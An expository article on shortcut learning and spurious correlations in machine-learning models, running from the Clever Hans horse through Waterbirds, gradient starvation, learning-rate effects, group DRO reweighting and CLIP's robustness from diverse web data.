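# Right answers for the wrong reasons: spurious correlations in vision and language models

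## What it means to be right for the wrong reasons

A machine-learning model can give correct answers by relying on something that merely accompanies the correct answer in its training examples. An image classifier, for instance, may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on. It will then do well on ordinary photographs of cows but fail on a cow at the beach. Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that performed in Berlin in the early 1900s.

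Hans, a horse owned by the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, appeared to count, add, read and know the calendar, giving most answers by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the horse's performance in *Clever Hans*, published in German in 1907. His main method was to vary whether the questioner knew the answer. When nobody present could see the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 8% of 49 trials; when the questioner knew the number, he did so in 98% of 42. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the totals.

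In tests with large blinders, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not, which suggested that he relied on a visual cue. Pfungst eventually found that questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, which set Hans tapping. When the count reached the right number, they unintentionally gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and Hans stopped. To check this, Pfungst gave the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

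A century later, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a close parallel in an image classifier. They compared two models trained on the same 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy, and their test scores did not reveal that they relied on different parts of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the lower left corner, and one model relied mainly on that tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture sharply weakened that model's prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The other model, a deep neural network, responded to the horse and rider, and its prediction barely changed when the tag was removed.

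### Cues, correlations and shortcuts

A *cue* is any feature of an input that helps predict the answer. The *intended concept* is the property that the designers want the answer to depend on, such as the horse in the picture or the sum of the two numbers. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and the answer that holds in the training data but is not part of what defines the answer, such as the link between the source tag and horses. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and gives right answers only while that correlation holds. Because the correlation is in the data and the shortcut is in the model, two models could learn from the same photographs and only one of them end up reading tags.

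Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a feature's correlation with the answer as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. If the task is to sort bird pictures by habitat, for example, the water is relevant and the plumage's correlation with habitat is spurious. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend much of their time on water. Others come from how people collect data, such as when photographers of waterbirds sign their pictures and photographers of landbirds do not.

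A correlation can be perfect and still be spurious, because this definition doesn't depend on strength. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. Location and shape both predicted the answer perfectly. The network learned to use location, and nothing in the training pictures could have shown that its designers intended it to use shape. The correlation's strength reflects only how often location and answer went together in those pictures. It is spurious because a moon moved to the top right would still be a moon. The definition that Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* excludes perfect correlations, because it requires the cue to occur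 with more than one answer in the training set. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects their definition for that reason.

The stars and moons example also shows why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. An *in-distribution test* uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training data, typically a random portion that the developers set aside. Rules based on location and shape both pass such a test. So does a rule that counts white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the data developers use to choose between candidate models often contains the same correlations, so selection can miss shortcuts too.

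A *shifted test* uses examples in which the correlation is weakened, removed or reversed. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between location and shape, their network's accuracy fell to chance. But a shifted test exposes only the rules that depend on what it changes. For example, varying the size of the shapes would expose a network that counts pixels, but not one that relies on location.

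### A worked example

For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, a dataset in which they controlled the correlation between bird type and background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The model's task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird.

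In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training pictures, 950 show the bird on its usual background and 50 do not. One rule uses only the background, while another uses only the bird and is wrong on 8% of pictures.

| Group | Pictures | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 100% | 92% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0% | 92% |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 100% | 92% |
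| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0% | 92% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 95% | 92% |

A *group* consists of all examples that share one answer and one value of the cue, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. If $a_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ that group's share of the pictures, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g.$$

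The two mismatched groups together hold 5% of the pictures, so getting all of them wrong lowers the background rule's average accuracy by only five points. A developer who compared the rules on an in-distribution test would choose the background rule, which scores 95% to the other rule's 92%. But the background rule's worst-group accuracy is 0%, while the other rule's is 92%. On a shifted test with equally many pictures in each group, the background rule would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

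Real networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on 4,795 pictures, of which only 56 showed waterbirds on land. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The worst-group accuracy is higher than a model that used only the background would reach, and much lower than one that ignored the background would. To measure the rare groups reliably, they put equal numbers of each bird on land and water in the test set, then weighted the average to match the training proportions. The 97.3% therefore estimates accuracy on pictures like those in the training set.

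Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if someone already knows the cue and can sort the pictures by it. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on the cue, since the group's examples may be few or hard.

### Finding out which rule a model uses

Pfungst worked out how Hans was answering by changing the signal and blocking the horse's view. Researchers test models in a similar way, by changing the cue or withholding the evidence. They can also inspect the internal activity that leads to a model's answer, which Pfungst could not do with Hans.

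Changing a cue gives the most direct evidence of whether a model relies on it. If pasting a tag onto a picture of a car changes the model's answer to "horse", the tag affects the answer, at least for that picture. An experimenter can also leave the cue alone and change the evidence so that a different answer becomes right. A model that relies on the intended concept should then change its answer. The weakness of the method is that somebody has to guess the cue. Schillings, one of Hans's regular questioners, tried to disturb the horse with various movements, failed, and concluded that visual signs had no influence on Hans. Pfungst remarked that Schillings did not know which signs were effective, since Hans ignored hand movements and sideways movements of the head. A negative result therefore rules out only the cue that the experimenter changed. The edit can also produce a misleading positive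 result if it alters more than intended, for example by leaving a visible seam around a pasted object.

Withholding the evidence means removing the part of the input that should determine the answer and checking whether the model stays accurate. Haynes and colleagues found that covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not hurt the performance of certain COVID-19 classifiers, which *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites as a sign that the classifiers relied on something other than disease. The removal has to be complete. Pfungst often could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge of an earlier, smaller set of blinders, and in those doubtful trials the horse was right 72% of the time. Counting them as trials without sight would have wrongly suggested that Hans needed no visual signal.

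Language researchers usually run this test by training a new model on the incomplete inputs. The standard example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Answering should require the premise. But in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained a model on hypotheses alone, and it got 70% right, compared with 91% for a model given both sentences.

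That 70% shows that the dataset contains a usable shortcut, but not that the model given both sentences takes it. To find out, Srikanth and Rudinger picked examples that a model could solve by a crude cue and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. For example, one hypothesis said that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicted this by having her walk the ox through a green field, while the new one implied it by putting her on the ox's back in the Sahara. On the 300 rewritten examples of this task, the full model was 76% to 90% accurate for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% accurate where "neither" had become "implies". So the model did use the premise, though unevenly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. This finding is a reason to apply that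 maxim with care, because a model may not be using the shortcut that would explain its score.

A model's failure on incomplete input also doesn't prove that a dataset is free of spurious patterns. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, planted one code word in each premise and one in each hypothesis so that only the two words together revealed the answer. For example, word A with word B meant "implies", A with F meant "contradicts", and A with D meant "neither". A model that sees only one sentence cannot exploit this pattern, but a model that sees both can score perfectly without understanding either. Natural data contain milder versions of this pattern. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised a model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although the extra noun looks useless to a human reader.

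Inspecting the model's internal activity can reveal cues that nobody had thought of. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag with heatmaps, which they computed by passing the output score backwards through the model and dividing it among the picture's pixels. When they sorted large numbers of heatmaps automatically, they also found that the deep network, which had relied on the horse rather than the tag, recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the picture's border. They had missed this when checking the heatmaps by eye.

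Heatmaps do not reliably reveal when a model relies on a spurious cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on planted cues, then tested several explanation methods on them, including heatmaps. The methods worked poorly when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmap-style methods also sometimes pointed to a spurious cue in models that did not rely on one.

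Another way to look inside a model is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether this means the model uses it. The study trained inference models on sentence pairs that were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the figures were nearly the same for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the models started with. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many different probes can reach the same accuracy by reading different directions in the activity, so accuracy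 alone cannot identify which direction, if any, the model uses.

Newer tools that put a model's internal activity into words have the same problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares them to Hans, because successful reconstruction confirms that a tool's output is correct but doesn't show how the tool arrived at it. An intervention is needed to show that a model uses what has been observed in its internal activity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes studies that now check their probes this way. Lapuschkin and colleagues had followed the same order, first finding the tag with a heatmap and then cutting it out of the image.

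Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what causes shortcuts, and therefore about how to remove them. Some think the training procedure must change because it favours whichever predictive cue is easiest to learn. Others attribute shortcuts to the training examples and expect broader, better-chosen data to break the misleading correlations. There is also evidence that models do learn the intended concept but fail to rely on it, in which case adjusting the final decision step might be enough. Advocates of hybrid systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, doubt that examples alone can specify a concept and want designers to build concepts and rules in. Some researchers also think the criticism is overstated, partly because they dispute which correlations should be called spurious.

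## The view that training itself favours shortcuts

On this view, a network can learn a shortcut even when nothing has gone wrong in training. Developers train networks to achieve low error on the training examples, and a shortcut is often enough to do that. The usual training method also tends to find the shortcut before the intended rule, which leaves little error from which to learn that rule.

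### What low error leaves undecided

Several rules fitted the stars and moons pictures, and the network learned the one based on location. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in a picture, could not have learned that shortcut. The pictures would have been the same, so the choice of rule depended on the network's design and not on the data.

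D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on an in-distribution test, even when the data and the architecture stay fixed. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Many pairs of numbers add up to 10, for example, and a program that returns one pair must choose it for some reason that the equation does not contain. In symbols, let $R(f)$ be the expected error of model $f$ on data like the training data. The models that the procedure might return are

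$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f : R(f) \text{ is close to the lowest achievable value}\}.$$

If this set contains both a shape rule and a location rule, a procedure that considers only $R$ cannot tell them apart.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by repeatedly training models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. The copies scored similarly on in-distribution tests but differently on stress tests, which compare results across groups, shift the data or edit single inputs. Copies that differed only in their seed could rely on different shortcuts.

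That variation rules out the possibility that models learn shortcuts only because the cue improves the best achievable score. If this were the only cause, identically trained copies should all fail in the same way. In some datasets, though, the cue does improve that score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the image. If so, the most accurate model for those data would have to use the marks. In the previous section's hypothetical bird pictures, the background rule also outscored the bird rule.

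If underspecification is the only problem, a model that follows the intended rule would score as well in distribution as one that relies on a shortcut, so developers could require the intended rule without losing accuracy.

Underspecification alone, though, would lead to an arbitrary choice among the rules that fit, so networks would sometimes learn the intended one. It also applies less directly to datasets with exceptions, such as Waterbirds, where some pictures contradict the background rule. A network that uses the background can fit the whole training set only by also memorising those pictures. Explaining why shortcuts would be the normal result requires a reason why training favours the easier rule.

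### Why the easy cue gets ahead

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones, even when the complex ones predict the answer better. It is usually explained by gradient descent, the standard training method. At each step, gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on some examples, then changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It does not compare whole rules, so a feature grows quickly if a small change to it reduces the error immediately. A few weights may be enough to respond to blue water, whereas recognising a bird's shape may require many weights to change together before the error falls much.

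Geirhos and colleagues list four influences on which features are easy for a model to learn: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method. For example, the architecture of a convolutional network makes location hard to use.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for when the spurious cue leads. Let $\alpha$ be the share of all training examples in which the cue agrees with the answer. Let $\beta_s$ be the strength of the spurious cue and $\beta_c$ that of the intended feature. Strength here means how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on other examples through that feature. At the start of training, the two features grow at the rates

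$$R_c = \frac{\beta_c}{2}, \qquad R_s = \frac{\beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2},$$

so the cue grows faster exactly when $\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$.

The factor $2\alpha-1$ comes from examples that cancel each other out. Take the 1,000 hypothetical bird pictures again, with $\alpha = 0.95$, and suppose the model adds a score for the bird to a score for the background. The *margin* $m$ is the amount by which the total favours the right answer, and it is negative when the model is wrong. Under the standard logistic loss, each picture contributes $1/(1+e^m)$ to the gradient, which is 0.5 at the start, when every margin is zero. All 1,000 pictures strengthen the bird score, by a total of 500. For the background score, 950 pictures strengthen it and 50 weaken it, which leaves 475 − 25 = 450. The ratio of 450 to 500 is 0.9, or $2\alpha-1$.

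If the cue and the intended feature were equally strong, the intended feature would grow faster, because it matches the label in every picture. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the cue must be more than 1.11 times as strong to grow faster. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the factor is 0.5 and the cue must be more than twice as strong. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the contributions cancel and the cue does not grow.

Fazla and Hashemi prove that when the condition holds, there is an initial period of training in which the expected margin becomes positive on examples where the cue agrees with the answer and negative on those where it conflicts. Training therefore at first pushes the model, on average, towards the wrong answer for waterbirds on land. They also trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and tracked its output for landbirds on land. Its output for the background alone settled much faster than its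 output for the bird alone.

The proof covers only an initial period of training, whose length it doesn't specify. It uses a linear approximation that suits very wide networks, and it assumes that separate sets of weights handle the cue and the intended feature. Fazla and Hashemi also treat the strengths as unknown. Until someone measures them, the condition can explain why training favoured a cue only after the fact.

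A second version of the analysis lets the strengths of the cue and the intended feature vary between examples. The network's prediction on a conflicting example then gets worse at first only if the cue is strong enough relative to the intended feature. The prediction might improve from the start for a waterbird with unmistakable plumage against a faint strip of land, but get worse at first for a small, blurred one in a forest. This could explain why a network that relies on backgrounds still classifies some birds on mismatched backgrounds correctly.

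### How an early lead holds back the intended rule

*Gradient starvation* may keep the intended feature from catching up with an easy cue that the model learns first. Once the easy cue has removed most of the error, little gradient remains for learning anything else. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) credit Pezeshki and colleagues with showing how adopting simple features early can harm the later learning of more informative ones.

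In the bird example, suppose the background is a strong enough signal that the network learns it first, and that the network has so far learned nothing about the birds. As the background score grows, the network classifies the 950 matching pictures correctly by a wider margin. Each picture's contribution to the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.12 at a margin of 2, and to 0.05 at a margin of 2.94. These pictures still show birds, and they made up 95% of the evidence for the bird rule. But the network already gets them right, so learning about the bird would reduce their error very little.

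Meanwhile, the model gets the 50 conflicting pictures wrong by the same margin, 2.94, and each now contributes 0.95 to the gradient. The two sets therefore contribute 47.5 each. These contributions cancel for the background score, so it stops growing. The bird score, which reflects the intended rule, still receives a gradient because the contributions add up to 95, but this is only 19% of the original 500.

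By the same arithmetic, for any $\alpha$, the background score stalls at a margin of $\ln(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$, and a fraction $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ of the intended feature's gradient remains.

| Share of examples where the cue agrees ($\alpha$) | Strength the cue needs to lead, relative to the intended feature | Margin at which the cue stalls | Intended feature's remaining gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
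| 75% | 2.00 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 95% | 1.11 | 2.94 | 19% |
| 99% | 1.02 | 4.60 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 1.002 | 6.91 | 0.4% |

When exceptions to the cue are rare, the network more easily learns the cue first, and less gradient remains once it has. With no exceptions, as in the stars and moons pictures, the network's reliance on the cue keeps growing and the remaining gradient shrinks towards zero. Geirhos and colleagues describe the usual loss function for classification as one that encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They compare this to *blocking* in animal learning, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts food equally well.

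### A proof for a small network

In the bird arithmetic, the two features are ready-made scores, but a real network has to build its features while it trains. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses that whole process for one artificial task. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent that uses a small batch of examples at each step.

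Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each either +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") rule, $y = -x_1x_2$. The third number is the spurious cue. It equals the right answer in most examples and its opposite in the remaining share $\lambda$, which is $1-\alpha$ in the earlier notation. The other $d-3$ numbers are random noise.

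| First number | Second number | Right answer | Third number in most examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Neither number alone predicts the answer, so a network has to combine them, but it can read the cue from one position. The XOR rule is always right and the cue is right in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of cases, so this is a clean test of whether training leads a network to use the simpler feature rather than the more accurate one.

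The network has two layers and $p$ neurons, and its output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\, w_j\cdot x).$$

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight $a_j$. Training starts from small random weights, adjusts both layers together and uses new examples at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide its course into three phases:

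1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the cue comes to have the same sign as its output weight. A neuron that raises the network's output then responds more strongly when the cue is +1, so every neuron pushes the answer towards the cue.
2. The weight on the cue then grows exponentially, because each step increases it in proportion to its current size. The XOR part of the weights grows proportionally too, but it starts much further behind. It affects the average output only on inputs where the rest of a neuron's sum happens to be close to zero, which rarely happens with many noise inputs. By the end of this phase, the network's answer simply matches the cue on almost all inputs.
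3. The last phase takes up most of training. The cue grows more slowly as the margins widen, while the growth of the XOR part now shrinks exponentially with the average margin. This is gradient starvation in a network that has to learn its own features.

The main theorem describes the outcome after roughly $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. With probability at least $1-d^{-C}$, for some large constant $C$,

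$$\text{accuracy where the cue agrees} \ge 1-d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy where it conflicts} \le d^{-C}.$$

As $d$ grows, the first accuracy tends to 1 and the second to 0. The network therefore does far worse on the conflicting examples than guessing, which would get half of them right.

An earlier proof by Margalit Glasgow shows that the same kind of network can learn XOR from about this many examples when the third number is pure noise, so a lack of data does not explain the failure. The network can also express the rule, which takes only four neurons. Adding an informative but imperfect cue is enough to prevent it from learning a perfect rule that it would otherwise have learned. This is the best theoretical evidence for the view that training itself favours shortcuts.

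### When the intended rule catches up

The theorem requires $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log(d)$, so the share of conflicting examples must tend to zero as the inputs get longer. Only the last phase, in which the network never recovers, depends on this assumption. The cue takes the lead in the first two phases even when $\lambda$ stays constant.

With a constant $\lambda$, the cue's weight can grow past the point where agreeing and conflicting examples balance and then start to fall, which weakens the suppression of the XOR part. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, several neurons began to learn the XOR rule around step 500 when $\lambda$ was large enough. In similar runs with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified all agreeing and conflicting examples correctly.

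The networks that learned XOR also retained the cue. Their neurons separated into two subnetworks, one responding mainly to the cue and the other mainly to the XOR rule, and the XOR subnetwork was larger when $\lambda$ was larger. Methods that retrain only a network's last layer rely on the intended feature already being present in the network.

LaBonte and Muthukumar support this eventual recovery with simulations and with a calculation for a single idealised neuron, but have not proved it for a whole network. In the calculation, the XOR part grows at the rate

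$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

That gives 0.28 when 5% of examples conflict and 0.014 when 0.1% do, about twenty times slower. For a constant share of exceptions, the evidence suggests a delay that grows as exceptions become rarer, rather than permanent failure.

The delay may still become permanent in practice. The network in this analysis sees new examples at every step, so it cannot get the conflicting ones right by memorising them. Ordinary training repeats the same limited set many times. Waterbirds has so few training pictures of waterbirds on land that a large network could memorise them while still using the background for everything else. Those pictures would then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so further training would do little to teach the network to use the bird instead. The analysis also covers only a two-layer network on one artificial task,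 which is a narrow basis for conclusions about large models.

### How the learning rate changes the outcome

If shortcuts come from the way networks train, changing the training settings should change how much a network relies on them. Barsbey and colleagues tested this by varying the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. They trained most of their networks to 100% accuracy on the training examples, then tested them on data in which the cue no longer predicted the answer.

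Three of their datasets combine familiar images. Colored MNIST shows handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the digit. Double MNIST puts two digits side by side, with the left one as the answer and the brighter right one as the cue. MNIST-CIFAR joins a photograph of an object to a digit that usually goes with that object, and the object determines the answer. The cue conflicted with the answer in 2.5% of training examples for the first two datasets and 10% for the third. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with gender as the answer and hair colour as the cue.

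| Dataset and network | Lowest accuracy across learning rates | Highest accuracy across learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, simple fully connected network | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA, Swin Transformer (worst-group accuracy) | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy, until training became unstable. The effect was small for the simple network on Colored MNIST and very large for ResNet50 on Double MNIST. For ResNet18 on Colored MNIST, varying the batch size or the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) also changed accuracy by more than 20 points.

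In Barsbey and colleagues' explanation, the cue also takes an early lead. Large steps then make the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident even on the conflicting examples it gets wrong. As confidence grows, the loss on wrong answers keeps rising while the loss on right answers approaches zero. In the bird example, the 50 conflicting pictures supply half of the total gradient at a margin of 2.94 and about 96% at a margin of 6. The effect is like giving the conflicting examples extra weight, and the resulting large updates disrupt the parts of the network that rely on the cue. With small steps this effect is weaker, and the network can keep its shortcut while it memorises the conflicting examples.

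Gradient starvation and recovery therefore have the same cause. As the network learns the cue, the examples where the cue agrees with the label stop contributing to the gradient. The intended rule loses most of its gradient, and what remains comes mainly from the examples where the cue and the label conflict. The network then either memorises those examples or finds a rule that covers them.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. Networks did better on the shifted tests if conflicting examples had at some point made up a larger share of their training loss. Barsbey and colleagues say they are far from a complete account. They also tested a rival explanation by Puli and colleagues, who attribute shortcuts to training's tendency to approach the solution with the widest possible margin and suggest that large learning rates help by preventing this. If so, large rates should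 bring the average losses on agreeing and conflicting examples closer together, but on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, small rates did that.

The result seems to conflict with earlier research. Summarising that research, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that large learning rates favour simple patterns shared across examples, while small ones make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise. Large rates could therefore encourage shortcuts, but they could also favour the intended rule, which, unlike a memorised exception, is shared across examples, including those that conflict with the shortcut. In both accounts, small rates make memorising easier, which is what allows a shortcut to survive in Barsbey and colleagues' explanation.

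The evidence is weaker for ordinary image collections, because nobody has labelled the cues in them. Barsbey and colleagues used heatmaps to estimate how much networks relied on backgrounds in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found that networks trained at higher learning rates relied on them less. This finding agrees with the other results but adds little to them, because Adebayo and colleagues showed that heatmaps can mislead about spurious cues.

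The learning-rate results support the claim that training affects which rule a network learns, since changing the rate more than doubled accuracy on Double MNIST with the same data. They count against the stronger claim that ordinary training must end in a shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume gradient descent has a fixed default behaviour, and should compare any new remedy with raising the learning rate. On CelebA, however, even at the best rate, the model misclassified more than half of the examples in its worst group.

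## The view that broader and better-chosen data is the cure

Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, a network learns an easy cue first only if that cue predicts the answer. Researchers who blame the data build on this point. If a training set shows each kind of bird on water as often as on land, learning the background does not reduce the error. The same network, trained in the same way, should then learn to recognize the birds themselves.

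On this view, models learn shortcuts because of how people choose the training examples. Ye and colleagues trace many spurious correlations to selection bias, including datasets too small to rule out wrong rules and datasets in which some groups heavily outnumber others. If so, more varied, better balanced and carefully selected data should remove shortcuts without a new architecture.

### Balancing the groups

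*Reweighting* makes examples from rare groups count more during training. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 bird pictures, each of the 50 mismatched pictures would count 19 times as much as a matching one. All four groups would then carry equal weight, and the background's contributions to the gradient would cancel.

Equal weight doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tested *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which concentrates on whichever group the model handles worst. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the largest group loss:

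$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $P_g$ for the examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. The algorithm also keeps an importance $q_g$ for each group, and these add up to 1. One update has three parts:

1. Draw an example from some group $g$ and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, then rescale all the importances so that they again add up to 1.
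3. Change the network's weights to reduce the loss on that example, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

Suppose each of the four bird groups starts with an importance of 0.25, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. That group's importance rises to 0.289 and the others each fall to 0.237. A group whose loss stays high keeps gaining importance until the network improves on it.

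Sagawa and colleagues published these worst-group accuracies in 2019:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

In this version of CelebA, the model predicts hair colour and gender is the spurious cue. Barsbey and colleagues used the reverse task. MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset in which words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. Reweighting did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, apparently because it put too much weight on the rarest group and too little on the others. On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%.

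The gains depended on preventing memorisation. With standard settings, the networks classified every Waterbirds training picture correctly, so every group's loss was close to zero and group DRO could correct very little. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training, and it made no difference on CelebA. The large improvements appeared only when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or strongly penalised large weights.

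Success on Waterbirds also may not carry over to other problems. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best correction methods on one benchmark can perform poorly on another.

### The argument from web-scale training

Reweighting deals with a cue that someone has already identified. A more ambitious proposal is to collect data so varied that many accidental correlations no longer hold, even if nobody has identified them. The main example is CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP learns to match each image with its text. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and chooses the closest match. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it requires no training on the task itself.

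CLIP stood out because it departed from a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested thousands of models on familiar data and on data from new sources, such as a re-collected test set or photographs from other wildlife cameras. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on suitably scaled axes, the models often fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models and the re-collected test set ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. More training examples of the same kind moved models along the line but not above it.

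Some researchers took this pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If models often improved on familiar data by exploiting such correlations, those improvements should often have made them worse on new data.

*Effective robustness* measures how far a model rises above the line. If $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary models, then

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{accuracy on new data} - \beta(\text{accuracy on familiar data}).$$

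Most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lost about 6. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that across several such tests, zero-shot classification closed up to 75% of the gap between familiar and new data.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated the source of this advantage in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Earlier experiments had shown that training on random subsets leaves models on the same line, so dataset size alone could not explain it. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained a CLIP-style model on the pairs. The model stayed close to the line for ordinary ImageNet models. They also replaced the captions in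 a web collection of 15 million images with class labels, and a classifier trained on those labels performed much like CLIP trained on the captions. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more diverse images. Captions helped indirectly, by letting researchers use varied images without labelling each one by hand.

The advantage of broader data can fade when developers fine-tune a model on narrower data. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that pretraining on a larger dataset could make ImageNet classifiers less vulnerable to spurious features, but that fine-tuning on ImageNet removed some of the benefit.

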